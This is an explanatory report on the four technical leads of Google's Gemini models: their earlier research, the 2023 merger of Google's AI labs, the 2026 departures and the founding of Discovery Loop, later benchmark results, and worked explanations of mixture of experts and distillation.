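# The technical leadership of Google's Gemini: Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Koray Kavukcuoglu and Noam Shazeer

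## How the four came to lead Gemini, 2023 to 2025

Gemini is Google's main family of AI models, built by its laboratory Google DeepMind. Of the four people best known for leading Gemini's technical development, Koray Kavukcuoglu runs Google DeepMind as of December 2026, and the other three left Google over the summer. Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI, Axios reported in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals joined two colleagues in a new company, Discovery Loop.

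Google began the Gemini program in 2023, the year it merged its two AI laboratories, and introduced the first models that December. They came in three sizes, Ultra, Pro and Nano, and accepted text, images, audio and video. Google has since built Gemini models into Search and its Pixel phones, and its chatbot app is also called Gemini. Thousands of people have worked on the program. The four leads stand out partly because of their titles and partly because the models are based on methods they helped invent years earlier.

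### Four careers in two laboratories

Dean spent 27 years at Google, according to a farewell memo from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, quoted in The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*. He became known for building the shared software that lets the company run one job on thousands of machines. According to the introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, he worked on MapReduce, which splits a computation across many computers and then combines the results; BigTable, a database spread over many machines; and TensorFlow, a toolkit for building and training neural networks. He also co-founded Google Brain, the company's deep-learning laboratory, and started the program that designs Google's own AI chips, the TPUs, according to Kan and colleagues.

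Dean's most important project for Gemini was probably Pathways, a system that he, Paul Barham and others described in 2022. It lets a single program direct an entire training run. According to the Gemini Team's *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first models, Google trained Gemini Ultra on chips in several data centers at once, and using one controlling program made the work far simpler. By the time of the Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), hardware failures were interrupting training several times an hour. The central controller could drop the failed chips and carry on after tens of seconds, instead of the ten minutes or more that engineers would otherwise have waited for healthy machines.

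Vinyals started at Google Brain. In about 2012, when he was finishing a doctorate and weighing Google's offer against another company's, Dean telephoned to persuade him to join. Dean told the story in a conversation among all four leads at the launch of Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2026, transcribed by The Transcript Desk as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. In 2014 Vinyals, Ilya Sutskever and Quoc Le published sequence-to-sequence learning, in which one neural network reads a whole sequence, such as an English sentence, and a second network produces another, such as its French translation. A year later he, Dean and Geoffrey Hinton wrote the best-known paper on distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs. At DeepMind he led AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II at the level of top human players. He also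 co-wrote the papers on Gopher, DeepMind's large language model of 2021, and on Gato, in 2022. Gato, the closest of these projects to what Gemini became, was a single network that could play games, caption images and move a robot arm.

Kavukcuoglu joined DeepMind in 2012, before Google bought it. A former aerospace engineer, he earned his doctorate at New York University under the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, according to Albergotti (2025) in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*. He led DeepMind's deep-learning team and co-wrote two of the company's best-known early papers. One introduced DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen's pixels and the score. The other introduced WaveNet, a network that generates speech one tiny slice of sound at a time.

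Kavukcuoglu met Dean when Google was negotiating to buy DeepMind, a purchase it completed in 2014 for about $500 million. Dean flew to London and, near the end of a day of half-hour talks, asked to see the code. Kavukcuoglu, who by his own account had reviewed nearly all the code written at the company, which had 55 to 60 people, took him through it file by file.

Shazeer had known Dean longest. When Google offered him a job in 2000, Dean phoned to persuade him to take it, and the two then shared an office for about three and a half years. In 2017 Shazeer and seven other Google researchers published the Transformer design (SiliconANGLE, *Google rehires founders of consumer chatbot startup Character.AI*, 2024). A Transformer relates every word in a passage directly to the others instead of working through them one at a time, and almost every large language model since, including Gemini, uses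 some version of it. The same year Shazeer, Dean, Le, Hinton and others published a form of mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the network work on each input. Shazeer also co-wrote the paper on LaMDA, Google's language models for conversation.

So Dean had recruited two of the other three and vetted the third's work. Much of this history comes from the leads' own recollections, told to a Google DeepMind employee on a Google program, where no one had a reason to bring up old quarrels. The papers are firmer evidence, and they show that people who later led Gemini had been writing together since the mid-2010s, across the labs that would later merge.

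### The merger of April 2023

In early 2023 Google was funding two separate attempts at a general-purpose model. Vinyals was leading some of the work at DeepMind, while Dean was helping to steer Pathways and the language models PaLM and PaLM 2. Dean objected to this arrangement in a half-page memo. In The Transcript Desk's transcript, he recalled complaining that the company was splitting its best ideas among research teams that hardly collaborated, and also splitting its compute, the processing power that limits how large a model anyone can train. He wanted one team to build one model. The name Gemini, Latin for "twins", refers to the two laboratories that would build it.

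Dean has suggested that Google release the memo, but for now the evidence for what it said is his recollection. The transcript's speaker labels need some care, because it repeats one exchange and attributes two of the jokes to different speakers the second time. But Dean's account of the memo is long and in the first person, and Kavukcuoglu mentions him by name when adding to it a moment later, so there is little doubt that the account is Dean's.

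Vinyals's reason for combining was that Google already had many machine-learning models in its products, and a single model stronger than their average would be a big jump for all of them. Kavukcuoglu said the research had changed. Ten years earlier, a laboratory could let people explore in parallel without worrying much about how to organize a team, but a frontier model had become one large operation that needed many researchers working on the same thing. Shazeer agreed that one unified team beats five small ones, though he was speaking with hindsight and had been running a startup in 2023. Dean admitted that combining was harder in practice because the two main groups were in London and California, eight hours apart.

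The memo shows what Dean wanted and why, but not how much it influenced Google's decision on the merger. Albergotti places the merger among the changes Google made after OpenAI's ChatGPT upset the technology industry, and Google would have faced that pressure without Dean's half-page memo.

Pichai announced the merger to staff in April 2023, in a text that he and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, published as *Google DeepMind*. The merger combined the Brain team and DeepMind in a new unit under Hassabis. Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai and serving both the new unit and Google Research, which Brain was leaving. Pichai asked him to help Hassabis set the direction of AI research and to lead the company's most critical technical projects in AI, "the first of which will be a series of powerful, multimodal AI models." Multimodal models handle images,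 sound or video as well as text. The series became Gemini.

On paper, the announcement put two people in charge of Gemini from the start. Hassabis, as head of the laboratory, was to lead the development of Google's most capable general AI systems. Dean was to head the project that would produce them, and he reported to Pichai, not to Hassabis.

### Titles in the Gemini reports

A revised version of the first Gemini technical report, which appeared after Google had renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini, lists Dean and Vinyals as "Overall Gemini Technical Leads (equal contribution)" and Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu as "Gemini Program Leads". The report defines an overall technical lead as responsible for the technical direction of the whole effort, and a program lead as responsible for its organizational aspects.

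By those definitions, Kavukcuoglu was not one of Gemini's technical leads in 2023, however much he influenced the technical work. The press tends to use "co-lead" for both jobs. In August 2026 The Next Web wrote that both of Gemini's co-leads had quit, meaning Dean and Vinyals. The same week, Kan and colleagues called Kavukcuoglu "the one remaining Gemini co-lead". The Next Web's count matches the report's technical title, while Kan and colleagues followed everyday usage at Google, where all four met as the Gemini leads.

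The credits also list roles below the top level. Slav Petrov had overall charge of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a finished model behaves. Groups of two to four co-leads ran text, vision, data, evaluation and infrastructure, and Jilin Chen led safety. The Gemini app had separate technical leads, including Quoc Le. Sanjay Ghemawat, Dean's longtime collaborator and later a co-founder of Discovery Loop, appears as a core contributor, as does Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. Within each role, the team listed names in random order and declared the contributions equal. The credits therefore show that Dean and Vinyals ranked equally, but not how they divided the work.

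Two years later, *Gemini 2.5* listed "over 3000 individuals across Google" under the single heading "Contributors", in random order and without roles. Gheorghe Comanici comes first only because of the random order. Dean, Vinyals, Kavukcuoglu, Shazeer and Hassabis are scattered among engineers and operations staff, so nobody could identify Gemini's leaders from this report alone.

Its bibliography is more revealing, because all four leads had published on techniques that the 2025 models used or built on. The Gemini 2.5 models use a mixture of experts, for which the report cites the 2017 paper by Shazeer, Dean and others. The smaller models in the series learn by distillation, for which it cites Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. Pathways coordinates the training. The report also cites a 2022 study, co-written by Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, of how networks that activate only some of their parts improve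 with size. These citations are good evidence of the four leads' scientific influence on Gemini, but they reveal little about how the four managed it.

### Shazeer's return in 2024

Shazeer was absent for Gemini's first year because he had left Google in 2021. In Contrary Research's *Character.AI*, he described leaving as the next step in getting the technology "out there to billions of users". Kruppa and Thomas (2024), in the Wall Street Journal article *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Bring Back an AI Genius Who Quit*, reported that Google had refused to release a chatbot he had developed, which broadly fits his explanation.

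In November 2021 Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, another Google researcher, founded the company that became Character.AI, which offers chatbots that imitate real people or fictional characters. By 2023 investors valued it at $1 billion. In November 2023 Reuters reported that Google was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars in the company, but Google eventually made a different deal.

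On August 2, 2024, Character.AI announced that it had granted Google a non-exclusive license to its language-model technology and that both founders would rejoin Google (Cai, 2024, *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal*). Some of the research team would go with them, and the startup's general counsel, Dominic Perella, would become interim chief executive, according to Bloomberg's *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal* (2024). Character.AI presented this as a change of strategy. It had needed to build its own models from scratch when it began, but others now offered good ones, and it preferred to spend its money on post-training and new products, according to CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal* and The Batch's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Google welcomed Shazeer back with "a small number of his colleagues",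 in a statement that Sportskeeda quoted in *Who is Noam Shazeer?*.

The Batch reported that 30 researchers, out of roughly 130 employees at the startup, followed the founders to Google to work on Gemini. If that is right, what Google called a small number was close to a quarter of the startup.

The $2.7 billion figure also comes from the press. Kruppa and Thomas attributed it to people with knowledge of the deal, according to the text of their article that OODA Loop reposted. Officially the payment was for the license, but they reported that many people inside Google saw Shazeer's return as the main reason for it. The figure is plausible and consistent with later coverage, such as Axios's 2026 reference to "more than $2 billion." The payment covered more than Shazeer's return. Bloomberg reported that the deal also bought out Character.AI's existing investors, and Google got a license and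 a research team as well. Google's link to the startup also exposed it to lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, which the two companies agreed in principle to settle in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

About three weeks after the deal, Google told staff in a memo that Shazeer would be a technical lead on Gemini alongside Dean and Vinyals, who had run the technical side of the program from the start. The Information first reported this. Reuters followed with *Google appoints former Character.AI founder as co-lead of its AI models* (Cai, 2024), and had also seen Shazeer's emailed reply, in which he called his new colleagues "the best team on earth building the most valuable technology on earth". The appointment is better established than the price because the memo was Google's own statement to its employees, even though the public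 learned of it through journalists.

### The chief AI architect

Google DeepMind's responsibilities grew meanwhile. In October 2024 it took in the team behind the Gemini app, under Hassabis. In *The AI opportunity*, Pichai (2024) told employees that putting the people who build the app beside the people who train the models would improve the feedback between them and get new models into the app faster. The move covered only one of Google's many products, and by 2025 the company's models were improving faster than its product teams could find uses for them.

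Kavukcuoglu, by then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, had worked on this problem informally for some months. He worked with product leaders on ways to use the models, and told people around the company what the models would soon be able to do so that they could plan for it. On June 11, 2025, Pichai made the work official. A memo that Albergotti reviewed named Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, a new post at the rank of senior vice president. His task was to "accelerate how we bring our world-leading models into our products", with closer integration and quicker iteration as the goals. He would move from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

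As chief AI architect, Kavukcuoglu reported directly to Pichai. He also remained chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, which Hassabis ran. This implies that he still reported to Hassabis too, though Albergotti mentions only the line to Pichai. Dean had reported to Pichai since 2023, so by the summer of 2025 two of Gemini's four leads had a reporting line to Google's chief executive that did not go through Hassabis.

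Kavukcuoglu's new job concerned products, and nothing in Albergotti's account of the memo took technical direction away from Dean, Vinyals or Shazeer. Formally, those three were responsible for how Gemini worked, and Kavukcuoglu for organizing the effort and getting the results into Google's products. Credit lists and memos can establish these formal roles, but they are a poor guide to who decided what, because people hold titles for years while decisions come up weekly, and Google has not said who made any particular choice. Guessing from expertise is also unreliable. The first Gemini models used multi-query attention, a way of making Transformers more efficient to run that Shazeer had published in 2019 as sole author, but he was running Character.AI in 2023, so someone else at Google must have chosen to use it.

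## The departures of 2026 and Kavukcuoglu's promotion

Shazeer was the first of the four to leave. On June 17, 2026, less than two years after returning to Google, he wrote on X that he would join OpenAI. Google thanked him for his "meaningful contributions", according to *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (Dey and Cai, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began, and added, "Only took 10 years", according to *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026).

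Shazeer called leaving "a difficult decision" but gave no reason. Little is public about his new job either. Chang (2026), in *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI*, wrote that he would research methods of building models. 龙玥's *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds, citing The Information, that he will explore new model architectures and keep developing the Transformer. It also makes the second-hand claim that he led pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for a new generation of Gemini models. If this is right, Google lost the person in charge of the stage that all later stages build on.

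### The memo of August 5

Seven weeks later Google put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Google DeepMind. Pichai and Hassabis announced the change in messages to staff, which they then published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis would stop running the laboratory day to day and become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He would also continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery business. Kavukcuoglu, as a senior vice president, would oversee Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams, and would remain chief AI architect.

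Kavukcuoglu now reported only to Pichai, which ended the dual reporting line he seems to have had since 2025. He did not get Hassabis's title, and Google DeepMind no longer has a chief executive. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reports that some employees took this as a sign that the unit was losing what remained of its independence.

Pichai announced Dean's departure at the end of his message. He wrote that Dean wanted "to try something new" and was starting an independent public benefit corporation (a company with a legal duty to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders) with Sanjay Ghemawat. Pichai did not mention Vinyals or Quoc Le, but the website of the new company, Discovery Loop, went live the same day and lists all four as founders. In a farewell on X that The Next Web quoted, Vinyals wrote that the person who had brought him to Google was now "challenging me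 to take the next leap".

Pichai may have left Vinyals out of his memo because he was mentioning only the two founders who had been at Google longest, but an employee who read only the memo would not have learned that Vinyals was leaving. Shazeer was already at OpenAI, so all three people who had shared the job of technical lead had left or were leaving.

Neither message named anyone to replace them. Hassabis wrote that Gemini was "in good hands with Koray and the leads" but did not say who the leads were. Google appears not to have named a new overall technical lead since. Kavukcuoglu may have taken on the technical direction himself or divided it among people one level below him. His name on the later model announcements does not show which, since the head of a laboratory would sign them either way.

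### Discovery Loop

The founders of Discovery Loop think that science is slow mainly because people have to do it one experiment at a time. The company wants AI systems to propose experiments, run them, read the results and use them to choose the next ones, with thousands of experiments running in parallel. Radical Ventures, one of its two lead investors, says on its page *Discovery Loop* that the company will begin by automating machine-learning research, with itself as the first customer, and then turn to problems in the physical world. The longer-term targets include better medicines and clean water.

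Le told Wired that the system might discover a different Transformer architecture, which is close to what Shazeer is reportedly looking for at OpenAI. Vinyals was more cautious. He worried about the first step, coming up with new ideas to try, because current models are not very good at it. That is a serious gap in a plan to automate research, and the founders have said they will concentrate on it.

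Dean told Wired that the idea had come together only in the previous few weeks, according to GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend*. He also suggested to The New York Times that a company of his own could make choices not purely in its financial interest, which would be harder at a public company like Google, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*.

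Alphabet is a founding investor in the company, though nobody has disclosed the size of its stake, and Google is supplying the computing power for at least the first year. Google and the company also plan to collaborate on research into machine-learning systems. Google therefore lost four senior researchers but still has a share in whatever they build, which it does not have in Shazeer's work at OpenAI.

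On December 2, 2026, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* that the company had raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, Alphabet took part, and the more than 200 individual investors included Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. The team had grown to 43 people and had built its own version control, file storage and scheduling software, as well as a system in which AI agents write code together.

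Dean also reported more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which agents try to improve the company's models and infrastructure. This is a small-scale form of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to help build their own successors. Reuters' *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean’s AI startup* (2026) repeated the figure from Dean's post. The figure counts attempts, and Dean did not say how many of them improved anything. He also wrote that his staff were at least ten times as productive per person as any he had seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he did not name. The funding shows that investors trust the founders, but it is still unclear whether the method works.

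### Competing explanations

Google announced the Hassabis and Dean moves on the same day, but a spokesperson told Axios that they were not connected. The reporting on Hassabis mostly fits this. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with his thinking, who said he had been giving up his daily duties for at least a year and handing Gemini and consumer AI to Kavukcuoglu. They also said that no one forced him out and that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. The Information went further and reported that Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory day to day.

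If Hassabis's withdrawal took a year and Dean's idea took a few weeks, the two decisions probably had separate causes. But Google was already an investor in Dean's company and its cloud provider when the news came out, so Google's executives must have known about his plans for a while and could choose when to announce them.

People close to DeepMind suspected that Hassabis's exit followed a falling-out at the top in which Kavukcuoglu had outmaneuvered him, according to the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, whom The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* cites. The Next Web calls this "informed speculation", and Google has not responded to it. The year-long timetable does not show whether Hassabis was giving up power gladly or losing it, because a gradual handover would look much the same from outside in either case.

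Dean's position before he left is also uncertain. Albergotti noted that he had few direct reports and did not run a major division. The Information reported internal "chatter" that he had become less central to Gemini, though employees still revered him. Gossip is poor evidence, and the number of direct reports is a weak measure of Dean's influence, since his job was to set direction, not to manage a department. His LinkedIn page still described him as Gemini's overall co-technical lead. But if the chatter was accurate, his departure did less damage to Gemini than his reputation suggests.

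The most detailed criticism of Google came from three current DeepMind engineers and a former employee, all unnamed, who spoke to Nolan (2026), for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Their main subject was Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google had unveiled this model in May and promised it for June, but missed that date and another in mid-July. (Nolan counts three missed deadlines, but gives dates for only these two.)

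The engineers blamed the delays on the models' weak coding performance. Business Insider, according to The Next Web, also attributed one delay to this. One engineer traced the problem to the summer of 2025, when Google was protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat while its rivals built models that could write software and carry out long tasks on their own. By the time Google saw how much this mattered, it was months behind. Albergotti put the gap in coding at roughly six months.

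The same engineers described burnout and aggressive recruiting by richer rivals. One reported working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time". Others were leaving for OpenAI and Anthropic to get shares before those companies went public. They also complained that power was moving from London to Mountain View, where Kavukcuoglu works. A fight over Google's defense contracts was hurting morale too.

A Google spokesperson told Nolan that power was not shifting to California, that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. The spokesperson said of the departures that people regularly moved between technology companies. Google confirmed that 3.5 Pro was still in testing and admitted that it needed to improve at coding and at tasks that models carry out on their own.

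Four people are a tiny sample of a program that employs thousands, and people who talk to reporters about a bad year may be unhappier than most. But they were right on the points that outsiders could check. They are less reliable on causes. Some company sources told Axios that low morale was partly responsible for the delay to 3.5 Pro, while Nolan's sources said that falling behind had lowered morale, and probably both happened.

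The engineers' explanations also do not fit everyone who left. Shazeer may have wanted shares before a public offering, since he went to a company preparing for one, but he has not said so. That motive does not fit Dean, Ghemawat, Vinyals and Le, who started a company with no product and no office. None of the four has publicly blamed 3.5 Pro, burnout or Kavukcuoglu. Vinyals may have left simply because the new idea attracted him and Dean, a close colleague, invited him, though he might have found it easier to refuse after a more successful year at Google.

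### Hiring and departures across the laboratory

The data firm Zeki tried to measure whether DeepMind was losing staff more widely, and Nolan (2026) reported its results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve people in these jobs for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about two. The comparable figures for 2025 were 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. A quarter of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic.

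This steep fall began well before the summer's departures. It is partly because a laboratory that has hired thousands of people has more of them to lose than a young one.

Zeki also reported a net loss of specialists in large language models and multimodal systems, who made up 19.2% of departures and 15.6% of hires. But these percentages are of groups of different sizes. If DeepMind was hiring two people for each one it lost, it hired about 31 of these specialists for every 19 who left. Their number was probably growing, though their share of the staff may have been shrinking. Zeki's figures exclude executives and managers, and do not measure how much a departing technical lead matters compared with an ordinary engineer.

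### Forecasts and test results

In response to the August news, Rohan Anil, a former distinguished engineer at Google, wrote, "It's so over." Peter J. Liu, another former employee, predicted that more talent would leave. Alphabet's shares fell about 4%.

Google's test results had been getting worse for months. In April, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), its Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for first place with one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. By August the firm's chief executive, Micah Hill-Smith, told Nolan that Google's strongest released model trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. That model was Gemini 3.6 Flash, from Google's smaller and cheaper class. Hill-Smith did not think this was fatal, because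 Google has its own chips, cloud business and products and could do well in AI without the best model.

Kavukcuoglu announced the Gemini 4 Argon model on September 30, eight weeks after the memo, in a post titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Argon scored 53 on the index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and put Google back among the top three laboratories, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro, joint first in April, was by then at 30. Only selected users could try Argon at first, but Google opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on October 13, as Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

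Gemini 4 Carbon followed on October 28 and took first place on Artificial Analysis' index with 59 points, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The firm had just replaced its index with a harder version, so this score is not comparable with Argon's 53 on the old one. On the new version, Carbon beat Argon by nine points but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by only one, according to the Chinese news site iFeng in *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026). Carbon also came second in Artificial Analysis' tests of coding agents, where Google had usually done badly.

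Carbon was the world's top-ranked model, but it had drawbacks. Huxiu reported that its hallucination rate, which is how often a model makes up an answer when it cannot give the right one, was 11%, against 4% for Argon. Developers found it two to four times slower. Google released it only to a small group, including some cybersecurity organizations.

Google lost first place within three weeks. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, scored 61 and ranked third behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The firm counted Neon as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, including Argon and Carbon. In August Google had been admitting that it was behind in coding, but as a coding agent Neon did about as well as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. It cost $6.86 per task,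 compared with $15.47 and $12.61 respectively.

Google seems never to have released Gemini 3.5 Pro. Artificial Analysis described Argon as Google's first model above the Flash class in more than seven months, so 3.5 Pro was still unreleased at the end of September. Google appears not to have said whether it canceled the model or used the work in Gemini 4.

The people who declared in August that Gemini was finished were wrong, at least about the next few months. Benchmark scores cannot test Liu's prediction, which was about people. They also don't show that the new leadership was better than the old. Google told Nolan before her August 10 article that it had already begun training Gemini 4, and Hassabis mentioned the model's progress in his farewell message. Dean and Vinyals were still Gemini's technical leads during at least some of that work, and Shazeer may have contributed before June.

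Kavukcuoglu's role is just as hard to isolate. If Albergotti's sources and The Information are right that he was already running Gemini before August, he was in charge during both the delays to 3.5 Pro and the recovery, and his promotion changed less than it appeared from the headlines. Models that Google began after August would be a fairer test of how the company manages without the other three.

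## What the leads have said about how Gemini is built

Logan Kilpatrick, who also works at Google DeepMind, interviewed the four leads together about Gemini at Google's I/O developer conference in May 2026, about a month before Shazeer announced that he was leaving. It is the last long conversation on record among all four. Where The Transcript Desk's speaker labels are doubtful, the leads often make clear who is speaking by mentioning their own work or calling one another by name.

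### One model for many kinds of data

Dean had argued for one model in his 2023 memo, mainly on grounds of staff and computing power. In the conversation, the leads added the technical argument that a model learning from several kinds of data at once should get better at each of them.

Kavukcuoglu's example was Gemini Omni, a model that can understand, produce and edit video. Google already had separate systems that turned text into video (Veo) and into images (Imagen). He wanted a single model because text holds a great deal of high-level information about the world, while video shows how objects move. A model that has learned from both might be able to simulate what will happen next and base its decisions on the simulation. Researchers could also inspect the simulation to see whether the model had understood the scene.

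Vinyals said that developers of earlier video systems had to work out by hand how to keep a scene consistent, and that objects often disappeared when they turned. He said that training on more data and a better mix of data had largely fixed this. Dean wanted models to handle data beyond the human senses, such as genetic sequences, chemical structures and recordings of robots grasping things. He said that including even a little of this data in training makes a model much better at handling more of it later.

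None of them gave a measurement. Kavukcuoglu called the transfer from text to video a "hope", though he thought the team was seeing it with each new version. More consistent video could also come simply from training on more video. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to train one model on video alone and a similar one on video and text, and none of the four mentioned such a test. Kilpatrick pointed out that adding a new ability to a model often makes it worse at something else, so engineers have to keep making trade-offs.

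When asked how many products Google would have in five years, Shazeer said one, "the model". Kavukcuoglu disagreed and expected Search to survive alongside many new products, because people like to choose what they are doing, whether that is checking a calendar or buying something.

### Mixture of experts

A model that does everything has to be large, and a large model is expensive to run if all of it works on every word. Mixture of experts reduces the expense. Some layers of the network contain many small networks, the experts, along with a gate that chooses among them. For each token (a word or part of a word), the gate scores the experts, picks the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the higher scores:

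y = Σ gᵢ(x) × Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the token's representation inside the network, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the gate gives it. The weight is zero for every expert the gate did not pick, so the computer can skip those experts entirely. If a layer has 64 experts and the gate picks two, the layer can store as much as 64 experts can hold but does only a thirty-second of the work of running them all. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

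Early in training, the gate may happen to favor a few experts. Those experts then get more training, improve and are chosen even more often, while the others learn almost nothing. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Dean and their co-authors added a penalty for uneven use to counter this. Their largest model was very large for its time, with 137 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns.

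Dean said he had wanted three things from Pathways before Gemini existed: a single model for many tasks, the ability to handle many kinds of data, and a large network that activates different parts for different jobs. He thought Gemini now had all three.

One of the four, probably Dean, was disappointed that Gemini's experts are all so alike. He had expected something "much more organic" by now, and more progress on continual learning, which means learning that goes on after training ends. The transcript attributes these remarks to Kavukcuoglu, but a few minutes later Kavukcuoglu said that Dean had always wanted a more flexible design, and that experiments had so far favored the existing one. The admission is useful because people at a product launch have little reason to volunteer that the design is less ambitious than they had hoped.

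### Distillation

Google also saves money by training small models to imitate large ones. Vinyals and Dean started working on this soon after Vinyals arrived at Google Brain. Geoffrey Hinton had tried the idea on a small set of handwritten digits, and Vinyals wanted to show that it worked at scale. Vinyals remembered sitting at Dean's desk while Dean wrote the code.

Vinyals said they trained 50 models on 300 million images. Some specialized in one group of categories, such as cars or wild animals. They then distilled all 50 into one model, which was much more accurate than a model trained directly on the images.

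*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Vinyals, Hinton and Dean, reports a more modest result. Its large image experiment used 100 million images and 61 specialists, and they wrote that they had not yet shown they could distill the specialists back into one network. They succeeded at scale in speech recognition, where one model trained on the outputs of ten kept more than 80% of the ensemble's gain in accuracy. Vinyals may have been thinking of later, unpublished work, or he may have merged two experiments in his memory after more than ten years, but the principle is the same in either case.

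In distillation, the large model is the teacher and the small one is the student. Both assign a probability to every possible next word. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, measures how far the student's probabilities (q) are from the teacher's (p):

L = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Mathematicians call this the KL divergence. It is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. Suppose a training text contains the sentence "She poured the tea into the cup", and both models have to predict the last word from three candidates.

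| Next word | Teacher (p) | Student (q) | Push from the text alone | Push from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| mug | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| river | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.20 |

The loss is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.50) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.25) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.25), or about 0.155. If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, the loss falls to about 0.017.

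The last two columns show why a teacher helps. They give the direction and relative size of the change that one training step makes to the student's score for each word. The text contains only the word "cup", so ordinary training lowers the scores for "mug" and "river" equally. Training on the teacher's probabilities leaves the score for "mug" unchanged and lowers only the one for "river". The student therefore learns from a single example that tea can go into a mug, which ordinary training would need other sentences to teach.

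The 2015 method also used a "temperature", a number that divides the models' scores before the computer turns them into probabilities. A temperature of 2 would change the teacher's probabilities to about 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14, giving unlikely words more weight. Vinyals said Google no longer needs the temperature tricks or 50 teachers, just one very good teacher and one student, with "modest tweaks" to the original recipe. Dean then called out "Don't tell!", and Vinyals did not describe the tweaks. Dean was half joking, but the exchange is a fair sign of how open the leads are about technical details. They explained what Google had already published and stopped when they got near what it had not.

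Vinyals's biggest pleasant surprise was that distillation kept working. He said that each new Flash model had roughly matched or beaten the previous generation's larger Pro model. He had expected the effect to fade after the first generation, when there was still a lot of waste to remove. Distillation is probably only part of the reason, since better data and training methods improve small models too.

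### A thousand times more data than a person

The four were less satisfied with how much data the models need. Shazeer said people learn about a thousand times more efficiently than large language models. A person might hear a billion words in a lifetime, he said, while a model trains on trillions and ends up with roughly similar abilities, better at some things and worse at others.

The arithmetic is reasonable. A billion words over 80 years is about 34,000 a day, which is a lot but possible for someone who talks and reads all day. A model trained on several trillion words gets several thousand times as many. The gap is even wider for a capable 20-year-old, who at the same rate would have heard only 250 million. But Shazeer was counting only words. People also see, touch and try things out, and get immediate feedback when they are wrong. The Transcript Desk's chapter list mentions this explanation,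 but the exchange is missing from the edited text.

Kavukcuoglu objected instead that evolution has already "pre-trained" people, so a baby does not start from nothing, and a fair comparison would have to count what its ancestors learned. Shazeer replied that "the source code is actually quite small". He seems to have meant the human genome, which has about three billion letters. Each letter is one of four and takes two bits to store, so the whole genome fits into about 750 megabytes. A trillion words of English take up several terabytes, thousands of times as much, so evolution could not have passed on anything like the contents of a model's training data.

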